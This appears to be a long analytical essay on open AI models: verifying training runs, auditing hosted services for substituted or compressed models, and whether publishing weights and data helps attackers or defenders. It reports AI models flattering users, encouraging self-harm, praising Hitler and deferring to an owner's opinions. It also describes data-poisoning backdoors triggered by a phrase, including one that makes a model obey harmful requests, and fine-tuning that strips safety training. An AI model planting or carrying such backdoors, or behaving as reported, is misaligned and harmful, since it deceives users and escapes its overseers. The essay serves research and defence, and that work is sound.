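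The table compares the schemes. None of them shows whether a company's website is running the verified model, which is a separate problem.

| Check | What it establishes | Cost | Trust that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The logged data leads approximately from one checkpoint to the next | Rerunning the chosen stretches | The log is not a forgery |
| Proof-of-training-data | The model learned from most of the listed data, in the listed order | About 1.3% of training, plus any reruns | The developer added nothing small |
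| Signed log (Training Witnesses) | Few or no updates differ from the declared ones | Up to 19% more training time | The developer cannot forge the sealed program |
| Exact replay (Open-1B) | Each replayed step is correct to the last bit | Training five to seven times slower, plus the replays | Honest auditors cover nearly every step, and the arithmetic library is sound |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer did the specified calculation | About 1,000 times the calculation, for fine-tuning | The cryptography is sound |
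| Attested hardware | The published code ran on the published data | Practical so far only for fine-tuning and small models | The chip's manufacturer and the seal |

### Harmful data in a verified corpus

Donaghy and colleagues are right that exact replay makes it possible, for the first time, to detect an attacker who uses undisclosed data to plant a backdoor. But they overstate what an auditor can learn when they write that the auditor can be certain which biases may be present in the model. The auditor can be certain which text the model learned from, but working out how that text affected the model's behaviour is a much harder problem.

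An audit can confirm that the published pipeline produced a model without revealing harmful content in the training data. Gensyn built Open-1B's corpus from four public collections of web pages, code and mathematics, and relied mostly on the filtering their makers had already done. If somebody had planted a handful of poisoned pages in one collection, Gensyn would have trained on them, every step would have matched its hash, and the model could still have contained a backdoor. Traits can also pass from one model to another through innocent-looking text. A perfect audit of Olmo 3 would confirm that the model had learned from text written by Qwen and GPT-4.1, but would not reveal any harmful trait hidden in that text.

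Verification would make the published data much more useful. A novelist who searched a verified corpus and didn't find her book could stop worrying that the model was trained on a different corpus. If researchers found poisoned documents, the developer couldn't deny having used them. Verification would also make publishing a false corpus much riskier, because an exact replay would almost certainly expose it if someone ran one.

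### Letting public randomness choose the data

A developer can influence a model without adding any bad documents, by choosing which of the available texts to train the model on and in what order. To remove this choice, Zingg and colleagues suggest that the developer first commit to a dataset by publishing its hash on a timestamped public ledger. A randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers nobody can predict, would then determine which part of the dataset the developer trains on and in what order.

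Setting the order of the training data with a random beacon would improve on the rule that Choi and colleagues use. Their order depends on the hash of the dataset and on a number that the developer picks, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. But a developer could also try many numbers and keep the order that suits it. Gensyn chose its own seed too (42, a common default among programmers). With a beacon, the developer learns the order only after it has committed to the data. It could still train several models with different beacon numbers and release its favourite. To prevent this, developers would have to announce every run in advance.

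The random selection also makes poisoning slightly harder. If the beacon picks half of the documents, a developer has to plant about twice as many poisoned ones to get the number it wants into the training run, which gives inspectors more to find. The benefit seems small, since doubling a handful of poisoned documents still leaves very few among billions. Zingg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether the idea reduces poisoning and whether it harms performance. It might harm performance, since developers such as Ai2 choose their data mixtures carefully. Perhaps a beacon could choose only within each category of text, with the developer setting the proportions in advance. Random selection also only helps if outsiders can check that the developer trained on the data the beacon selected.

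### What would settle it for the largest models

Open-1B is very small by current standards. Training it took about 4.5 × 10²¹ calculations, judging from the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than 8,000 times as many, for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. Paying five to seven times as much is tolerable for a demonstration, but it would have raised the price of Olmo 3's $2.75 million training run to between $14 million and $19 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think developers of the largest models will accept only a few per cent in extra cost.

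The slowdown from making training reproducible may depend mostly on which chips the auditor has to use. Gensyn's software is slow because its results have to match on a laptop, an Apple chip and a data-centre GPU alike. If auditors use the same kind of chip as the developer, ordinary determinism may be enough, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that it slowed a model with 7 billion weights running on eight GPUs by only 1.6% to 8.2%. Fewer people would then be able to audit the model, but that trade-off seems worthwhile for models that cost millions to train, because their auditors would mostly be universities, regulators and national laboratories anyway.

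Ai2, IFM or the Swiss team could soon test this by training its next model of about 30 billion weights in deterministic mode, publishing the exact order of the data and a hash of every step, and asking another institution with the same chips to replay randomly chosen steps. The test would show how much deterministic mode slows training and whether the hashes match across two data centres. The hashes might differ even if everyone is honest, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. In a six-week run on a thousand chips, some steps could contain an error that nobody can reproduce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing such errors from cheating as an unsolved problem.

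The schemes also need testing against real opponents. A laboratory could train several small models, cheat on some of them, and give the logs of all of them to auditors with a fixed budget. Some of the cheats should be small and confined to a few steps, since sampling misses those. Liu and Sharma tried attacking their own method, but people with a financial stake in the outcome would probably try harder.

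Verification methods still largely leave out mixture-of-experts training and reinforcement learning, and the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not handle either yet. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which each token activates only some of the weights. In reinforcement learning, the developer can't commit in advance to text that the model has yet to write, and an auditor would have to replay the generation of that text as well as the training on it. Since harmful habits often come from post-training, verifying only an assistant's pre-training would leave out the stages that many auditors care about most.

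Open-1B also makes it easy to find out whether anyone will do the checking. A year after the release, Gensyn could report how many of the 80,957 steps outsiders have replayed. If nobody pays $42,000 to check a complete run when all the data and tools are available, it is hard to see who would pay millions to check a larger one unless a law required it.

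## Whether outsiders can inspect the system that answers users

If volunteers replayed every step of Open-1B's training and every hash matched, they would know where its weights came from. But someone who typed a question into a website offering Open-1B still couldn't be sure that those weights had produced the answer, or know what else the website had sent the model with the question. Most people use language models through services like this, so the published model is only part of the system they use.

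### Between the question and the answer

When a user sends a question to a chat service, the host's software usually adds a system prompt. It may also add notes from the user's earlier conversations (memory) and documents retrieved from the web. Some services then choose between several models, for example sending easy questions to a cheaper one. The host may have compressed the model's weights, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. If the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, the software has to recognise the call, run the tool and return the result to the model. Filters may block the question or the reply.

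How much of this outsiders can see depends on who runs the model:

| Layer | Closed service | Open-weight model on a company's servers | Open-weight model on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A few companies publish it | The host decides whether to publish it | The user writes it |
| Compression | Secret | Some hosts disclose it | The user chooses it |
| Routing between models | Mostly secret | The host names a model, and users take its word | None |
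| Filters | Users can only probe them | Users can only probe them | None unless the user adds them |
| Retrieved documents and memory | Users may see links or saved notes, but not how the software selects them | Often under the customer's control | Under the user's control |
| Tools | Few full descriptions | The customer often defines them, but the host's code handles the requests | The user can read the code |

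The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their chat products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Anthropic's published prompts leave out tool descriptions. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that DeepSeek and Meta had released their models' weights but kept the prompts of their own chat services secret.

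Even when developers pay for direct access to a model and write their own system prompt, the provider may add a hidden one. Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's developer interface and got the right answer, which the model could not have learned in training. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, concedes that the site cannot rule out hidden processing in closed models.

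Outsiders know even less about agents, products in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of only four of 30 agents publish a safety document about the agent itself.

### Grok's published prompts

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change.

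Outsiders were soon able to read xAI's editorial instructions. On 8 July Fortune (2025) reported that in the latest version xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views as long as it could substantiate them.

Outsiders could also run experiments. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through the developer interface, each time with one of xAI's past system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The newspaper may not have tested exactly the model that ran on X, but the experiment is good causal evidence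 because only the prompt changed. It also took far less work than tracing a political leaning through trillions of tokens of training data.

But the published prompts did not explain Grok's worst failure. On 8 July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that an update to other code had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, and that together these made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appeared nowhere in the published history.

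People who had read the published prompt could reasonably have blamed the line about "politically incorrect" views. xAI blamed a line that wasn't in the published prompt, and readers couldn't check which explanation was right. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live, because copying prompts by hand was clearly not working.

In another fault that month, Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about immigration. The Decoder noted that its system prompt didn't tell it to, so automatic publication of the prompt would not have explained the behavior. xAI said that the model had no opinion of its own but identified xAI as its maker, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) reported that xAI added instructions against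 both behaviors and published them. The cause was how the model used its search tool, and outsiders noticed it only because Grok displayed its reasoning and searches.

### One model on many hosts

With open-weight models, outsiders can also compare results from different companies running the same weights. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics competition 32 times on each of 11 hosts. Six hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, scored 36.7% (Willison 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). Azure had been running old software that ignored how much reasoning the customer asked for and always used the medium setting. Microsoft fixed this, and within days Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

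Artificial Analysis (2026) turned such comparisons into a regular index in August 2026. It runs each model's official weights on its own machines with the developer's recommended settings and publishes the commands. It gives each host the same tests of tool use, difficult academic questions and long documents, and reports the results as a percentage of its own copy's. Some hosts of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits scored at most half as much as the reference copy on the academic questions. On tool use, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

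The later figures in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* cover 15 hosts. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference. Groq scored 90%, Together AI 81% and Google's Vertex 78%. Together AI had been among the six best in the mathematics test a year earlier, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee good results on others.

These gaps don't show that hosts are cheating. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, investigated complaints about low scores and traced many of them to hosts using the wrong settings for choosing the next token. But it also found subtler differences between its own service and others, which *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls "widespread". Moonshot now publishes tests for hosts, which take about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight chips each.

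Moonshot has a commercial interest in making rival hosts look unreliable, but engineers outside the company have had similar trouble. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Tool calling was at first "broken" on vLLM, although the model had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests on Moonshot's service without a formatting error.

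### Why identical requests get different answers

A customer can't check a host by sending one question to two services and comparing the replies, because even a single service often gives different replies to the same question. The software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model predicts. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, about four in ten identical requests will get "no". A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

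A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero. A host processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which numbers are added, so the reply may depend on how busy the host is. Changing the order can produce the same kind of rounding differences that make two training runs diverge. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token.

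### Catching a substitute

Auditors instead collect many answers and test whether they could all have come from the same model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the question formally. Let P(y|x) be the probability of answer y to question x. An honest host satisfies

P_service(y|x) = P_advertised(y|x) for every x

and the auditor looks for evidence against this. One method counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token, and then calculates

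difference = A + B − 2C

where A is the average count for pairs of answers from the service, B the average for pairs from the auditor's own copy of the model, and C the average for pairs with one answer from each. If all three averages are 12, the difference is 0. If C is only 9, it is 6. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often chance alone gives a difference that large.

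Tests like this detect a completely different model far more easily than a compressed version of the right one:

- A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing was right about 98% of the time for different models, and about 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. For compressed and uncompressed versions of one model, Cai and colleagues found that classifiers did no better than a coin toss.
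- Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Models rarely know their own size or compression, and a host can simply tell them to give another name.
- The shuffling test usually missed compression in smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but less well when the host used the compressed version for only a fifth of the answers.
- The probabilities behind each token are better evidence than the text, but in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, didn't supply them.

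A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that is harder to evade. The auditor ranks each answer from the service among answers that a trusted copy of the model gives to the same question. If the service runs the real model, its answers should be spread evenly across the ranks. The test detected a 4-bit compressed version of Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 more reliably than two older methods, including when the host mixed in answers from the original model.

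All these tests need genuine answers for comparison. Auditors can produce these themselves for an open-weight model, but for a closed model they have to rely on the company's official service. This means they can catch an unauthorised reseller but not the company itself. At most, they can notice that the company's service has changed since they last tested it.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied such resellers, which they call "shadow APIs". These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the companies don't offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. They identified 17 of them, which 187 research papers had used. They tested 24 model offerings from three popular ones by sending carefully chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. Eleven failed this check, and another three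 differed substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues don't present this as proof of fraud, because a match with another model's fingerprint is probabilistic and scores may drop for other reasons. They also don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test. Still, a researcher who published results for "Gemini" obtained through one of these resellers can't know which model produced them.

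### What deterministic inference would change

If a host's software always gave the same answer to the same input, an auditor with the weights could repeat a single request and compare the two answers token by token. Willison notes that a public set of test cases would then be enough to check a host. Any customer could also save an ordinary answer and have someone check it later, so the host wouldn't know which answers would be checked. If a host used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, checking 300 random answers would have about a 95% chance of catching it, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The statistical tests struggle to detect cheating even when it is much more frequent.

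For their answers to match, the host and the auditor would need the same kind of chip or something like the slower arithmetic that Donaghy and colleagues built for training. The slower arithmetic would be a drawback for hosts, which compete on speed and price. The host would also have to disclose everything it sent to the model, including the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the random seed. If it kept an instruction secret, its answers wouldn't match the auditor's even if it was using the right model.

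### Running the model locally

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid most of these problems. As Zingg and colleagues point out, nobody can secretly swap the model for a completely different one, and users can be sure that the model they benchmark is the one they use. They can also compare the file's hash with the developer's to check that nobody has tampered with their copy.

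Outsiders who run a model themselves still have to choose the software and the degree of compression, and the vLLM case shows that this can go badly wrong. Large models also need expensive machines. Artificial Analysis ran its reference copy of gpt-oss-120b on eight data-centre chips, although a compressed copy will run on much less hardware.

Researchers learn little about a service by testing a local copy of its model when the service adds its own instructions and filters. If a hospital's chatbot runs on Olmo, a local copy of Olmo may refuse questions that the chatbot answers, or the reverse. But one laboratory with a trusted copy of a model can check a host against it on behalf of thousands of customers who cannot run the model themselves. This requires the weights and the recommended settings, not the training data, so a fully open model has little advantage here over an open-weight one.

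### Checking a service against its description

To check whether a service matches its description, outsiders need a description more specific than the model's name. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied the hosts on a Chinese platform, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. They argue that a service consists of a particular version of a model from a particular provider at a particular time, along with its length limits, price, speed, reliability and technical interface. A useful description would also include the hash of the weights, the degree of compression, the system prompt, the filters and the default settings. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* already gives most of the technical details for its reference copies, so hosts could do the same.

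For an open-weight model, an independent laboratory could then set up a copy from the description and compare it with the service. It should send ordinary questions from ordinary customer accounts at random times over several months, because hosts can change their software the day after a test and the results in the index are dated snapshots. The laboratory should also run the test on two copies that both match the description, to see how often it raises a false alarm, and on deliberately compressed copies, to see what it misses. A host that passed could still be using a substitute for a small share of requests, but the laboratory could estimate how large that share might be.

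This wouldn't work for a closed model, because outsiders have no copy of it. Cai and colleagues favour the sealed hardware that some developers have used to attest training, which could also sign a hash of the weights and code behind each answer. The hash of a secret model is no use to a customer by itself. But an outside evaluator such as METR could publish the hashes of the version it had tested and of the system prompt, and customers could check that their service was running the same version and prompt.

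## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a model's weights, data and code gives attackers the same access as auditors. Some attackers want the model's help, for example in breaking into a company's network. Others want to corrupt a model that people rely on by planting material in its training data, which is called data poisoning. The public argument about open models is mostly about the weights, which matter a great deal to attackers who want a model's help but much less to those who want to poison one.

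### What the weights give attackers

People who download a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring that a company can impose on its own service. They can also remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

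Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to remove, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo the existing methods with at most several hundred steps of further training. Tse and colleagues note that users can also wear safety training away by accident when they fine-tune a model on common, harmless datasets.

A developer can't correct a mistake in weights it has already released. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It can't do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people download more than 3 million times a month.

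The harm a stripped model can do depends on what it could do before, since Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can't raise a model's abilities without limit. British and American government agencies tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, TechInformed reports, compared with 11 for the previous best open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, but warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

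Criminals already use such models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

The best models are too large for some attackers to run. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is far too much for a home computer. Tse and colleagues therefore expect most misuse of the largest models to come from well-resourced attackers.

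### What the weights give defenders

Much of what defenders know also comes from open weights. Zingg and colleagues point out that researchers found many weaknesses of language models by studying open ones, then applied the lessons to closed ones. Companies can run an open-weight model on their own machines to look for flaws in their software without sending their code to a supplier.

Zingg and colleagues think that open weights favour the attacker, because models are hard to patch and the victims may never have used them. This argument is strong for biological weapons but weaker for hacking, where defenders can repair the software under attack instead of the model. If a model finds a flaw in a web server, a patch protects everyone who installs it, even if attackers still have the model. The outcome depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly people install the patch.

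### What the data and code add

Someone who has a model's weights can already remove its safety training. Zingg and colleagues describe several other things an attacker could do with the rest of the pipeline.

Published data shows where safety training is thin. Models are worse at recognising harmful requests in languages that are rare in their training text, and anyone with the corpus can count the text and safety examples in each language. But an attacker who has the weights can test the model in different languages, or fine-tune it and use any language. The count is mostly useful against a fully open model that someone else hosts, which the attacker can't fine-tune. Defenders can use the same count to decide where to add safety examples, and Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that adding them reduces the problem.

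Knowledge of a data filter is more useful to an attacker, because the weights don't reveal it. A poisoner who knows how a developer filters its text may be able to write documents that pass. A filter published with a finished model comes too late to help anyone poison that model, but it helps with the next one if the developer reuses the filter. Developers could reduce this risk by changing the filter between models and publishing each version only after they finish collecting data.

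In one respect, publishing more is safer. Some developers release a list of web addresses instead of the training text, and whoever controls those pages can change them later. People who rebuild the corpus may then download text the developer never saw. Publishing the text itself, or a hash of each document, would prevent this.

Open code also lets outsiders look for tampering. They can check whether the code that selects and loads the data manipulates the choice or order of documents, and they don't need to understand the weights to do this.

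### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

An attacker can poison a model even if the developer publishes nothing, because training data comes from the public web, where anyone can post a page. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, so larger models, which are trained on more text, would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others, pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and on twice the usual amount. The team scattered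 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and repeated every combination from three random starting points, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

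The result also held for other behaviours and stages of training. In one experiment, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These experiments don't show that someone could plant a working backdoor in a finished assistant. The team didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more documents. But the trend is bad for developers of large models, because as corpora grow, attackers have more places to plant their documents and need hardly any more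 of them.

The study is also an example of defenders benefiting from a complete pipeline. The team ran the language-switching experiment by restarting EleutherAI's Pythia model from a public checkpoint saved halfway through training, which required the code and the optimizer state as well as the weights. With the final weights alone, the team would have had to pay for its own full training runs.

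### Why an open corpus doesn't expose the poison

Olmo 3's pre-training mix contains 3.87 billion documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, that would be about one in 15 million. Suppose an auditor had a program that recognised every poisoned document and wrongly flagged only one innocent document in a thousand:

wrongly flagged = 3,870,000,000 × 0.001 = 3,870,000

share of flagged documents that are poisoned = 250 / 3,870,250 ≈ 1 in 15,000

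Reading the flagged documents at one a minute would take a full-time employee more than 30 years. Assuming the program would work is also optimistic, because the auditor doesn't know what the trigger is or what the backdoor does. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which attackers trained a behaviour into a model without it ever appearing word for word in the data, and a theoretical result that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone with the weights. They conclude that publishing the data and weights doesn't meaningfully help people detect a poisoned model.

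An open corpus becomes much more useful once somebody notices a model behaving strangely. If a user reports that a phrase makes the model write nonsense, anyone can search the corpus for documents containing the phrase, see which websites they came from and check whether other corpora contain them. With a closed corpus, only the developer can do this, and outsiders have to trust its account.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

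Attackers can remove safety training from released weights, so some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering the training data. The best-known test of data filtering is O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with biology.

Their filter had two stages. The first passed every document that contained fewer than two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen", about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then judged the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had caught, 8.4% of the pre-training documents.

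The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. It tested them on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Language models can often guess the right option from the wording, so the team dropped questions that other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a harder format, which showed the model one answer at a time, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

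The team also attacked its own models by training them on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best protections added after pre-training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid those later protections.

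O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which an attacker could easily afford. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since the public dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Adding a protection that disrupts the model's internal activity on the subject prevented this, but no combination of protections withstood both further training and information in the prompt.

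Later studies disagree about how durable the protection is:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and found filtering up to ten times as robust as unlearning in models with 1.8 billion weights. The advantage grew with the size of the model.
- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences. Training on the removed proteins restored the ability almost completely, though larger models needed more computation.
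- Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the advantage of filtering can vanish or even reverse under a different attack.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by also training the model to be bad at the unwanted subject throughout pre-training. With 1 billion weights, attackers needed over 20 times as much text to bring medical knowledge back as they did after filtering alone.

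The result from Rosati and colleagues is the most worrying, although their attack was short and the filtered model still did somewhat worse on questions it had not trained on. It means that a developer who has removed the data can't know how well its model will resist attack without testing it against several attacks, and a new one may still succeed.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of the training data did not consistently make models more resistant to tampering. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. This fits Rosser and Lee's finding that filtering Olmo 3's example answers did not remove most of its habits.

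### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the mid-training text and reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It kept the general programming tasks. The released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

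Moonshot appears to have met that aim. ITHome reported that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, another hacking test, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.0. But The Indian Express reported that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so attackers who download open models gained something from the release, although less than they might have.

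The modest effect isn't surprising. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than virology does with history, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem for filtering. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much further training it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points, which is what matters most for a model that anyone can modify.

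The developer Reflection excludes exploit collections and malware source code from its training data, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model and that Alibaba released its newest flagship without the weights. They link these decisions to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for cyberattacks.

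Most developers say little about their filters. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but that such results are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed. They want developers to be open about methods and tests as well as weights.

### How much risk full publication adds

Attackers who want help from a model will usually choose the most capable one they can get. Fully open models are probably at least a year behind the best closed models, and they also trail open-weight models such as K3.1 Pro. Publishing Olmo 3's training corpus therefore does little for an attacker who can download K3.1 Pro, and even one who prefers Olmo gets most of the benefit from its weights.

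The main exception is the dangerous text itself. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed, as a precaution. If attackers lack good training text, a developer that filters out dangerous material should not publish a collection of it. Nor should the developer publish the unfiltered text together with the filter, since attackers could use the filter to find the dangerous material. The model would still be fully open for the purposes of most audits, because outsiders could see everything it learned from. They could not check whether the filter had removed too much, but a chosen inspector could.

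A complete recipe may also help a hostile government or a well-funded group train its own model. At present the recipe adds little, since they can start from stronger open weights. It would matter more if a fully open model reached the frontier, because it would then help readers build the next model as well as use the current one.

Defenders gain less from the data than supporters of openness often suggest. They can't reliably find poisoned documents in it, and they can study jailbreaks with the weights alone. But publication lets them trace a known backdoor, check loading code for manipulation, and run experiments like the one on Pythia. For a model that trails the frontier and whose weights are already public, these gains seem larger than the extra help to attackers, provided that the developer withholds dangerous text and doesn't rely on a published filter to keep out poisoned documents.

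### Measuring both sides' gains

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether publication helps attackers more than defenders, because most studies give attackers or defenders one kind of access and compare methods. Researchers could instead keep the task the same and give teams with equal budgets different access: only a model's weights, the weights and data, or the whole training pipeline.

The attacking teams would try to bring back knowledge that the developer had filtered out, get harmful replies from a hosted copy, and get planted documents past the filter for a new model. The defending teams would look for a planted backdoor, trace its source and repair the model. Harmless stand-ins, such as medical knowledge and a backdoor that produces gibberish, would make the experiment safe to run. For each task, the researchers would calculate

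gain from publication = cost with the weights only / cost with the whole pipeline

A gain of 1 would mean the data and code made no difference. If attackers gained 1.1 and defenders gained 3, the case for publishing would be strong. If attackers gained 3 on the filter task alone, developers could publish everything except the filter. These ratios would still need interpretation, because one successful attacker can share a stripped model with everyone, while a defender's repair protects only the people who install it.

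The poisoning task requires training new models, which is affordable at a small scale. Luo and colleagues estimate that training a model with 2 billion weights costs $4,400, so twenty complete runs would cost $88,000. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes with model size, so results from small models may be a reasonable guide for poisoning. They would be a worse guide for filtering, because several studies found that the effort needed to restore lost abilities depends on model size.

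## Whether disclosure has made developers answer for their models

Defenders can use a published pipeline without the developer's help, but holding the developer accountable requires it to respond. Companies have now disclosed enough, some voluntarily and some under legal pressure, for others to check how often developers do respond.

### How much the largest companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index checks companies against 100 indicators. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote reports on their own practices, and the team collected the information on the other six itself. Twenty of the indicators concern training data, such as its main sources, size and processing methods.

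The companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

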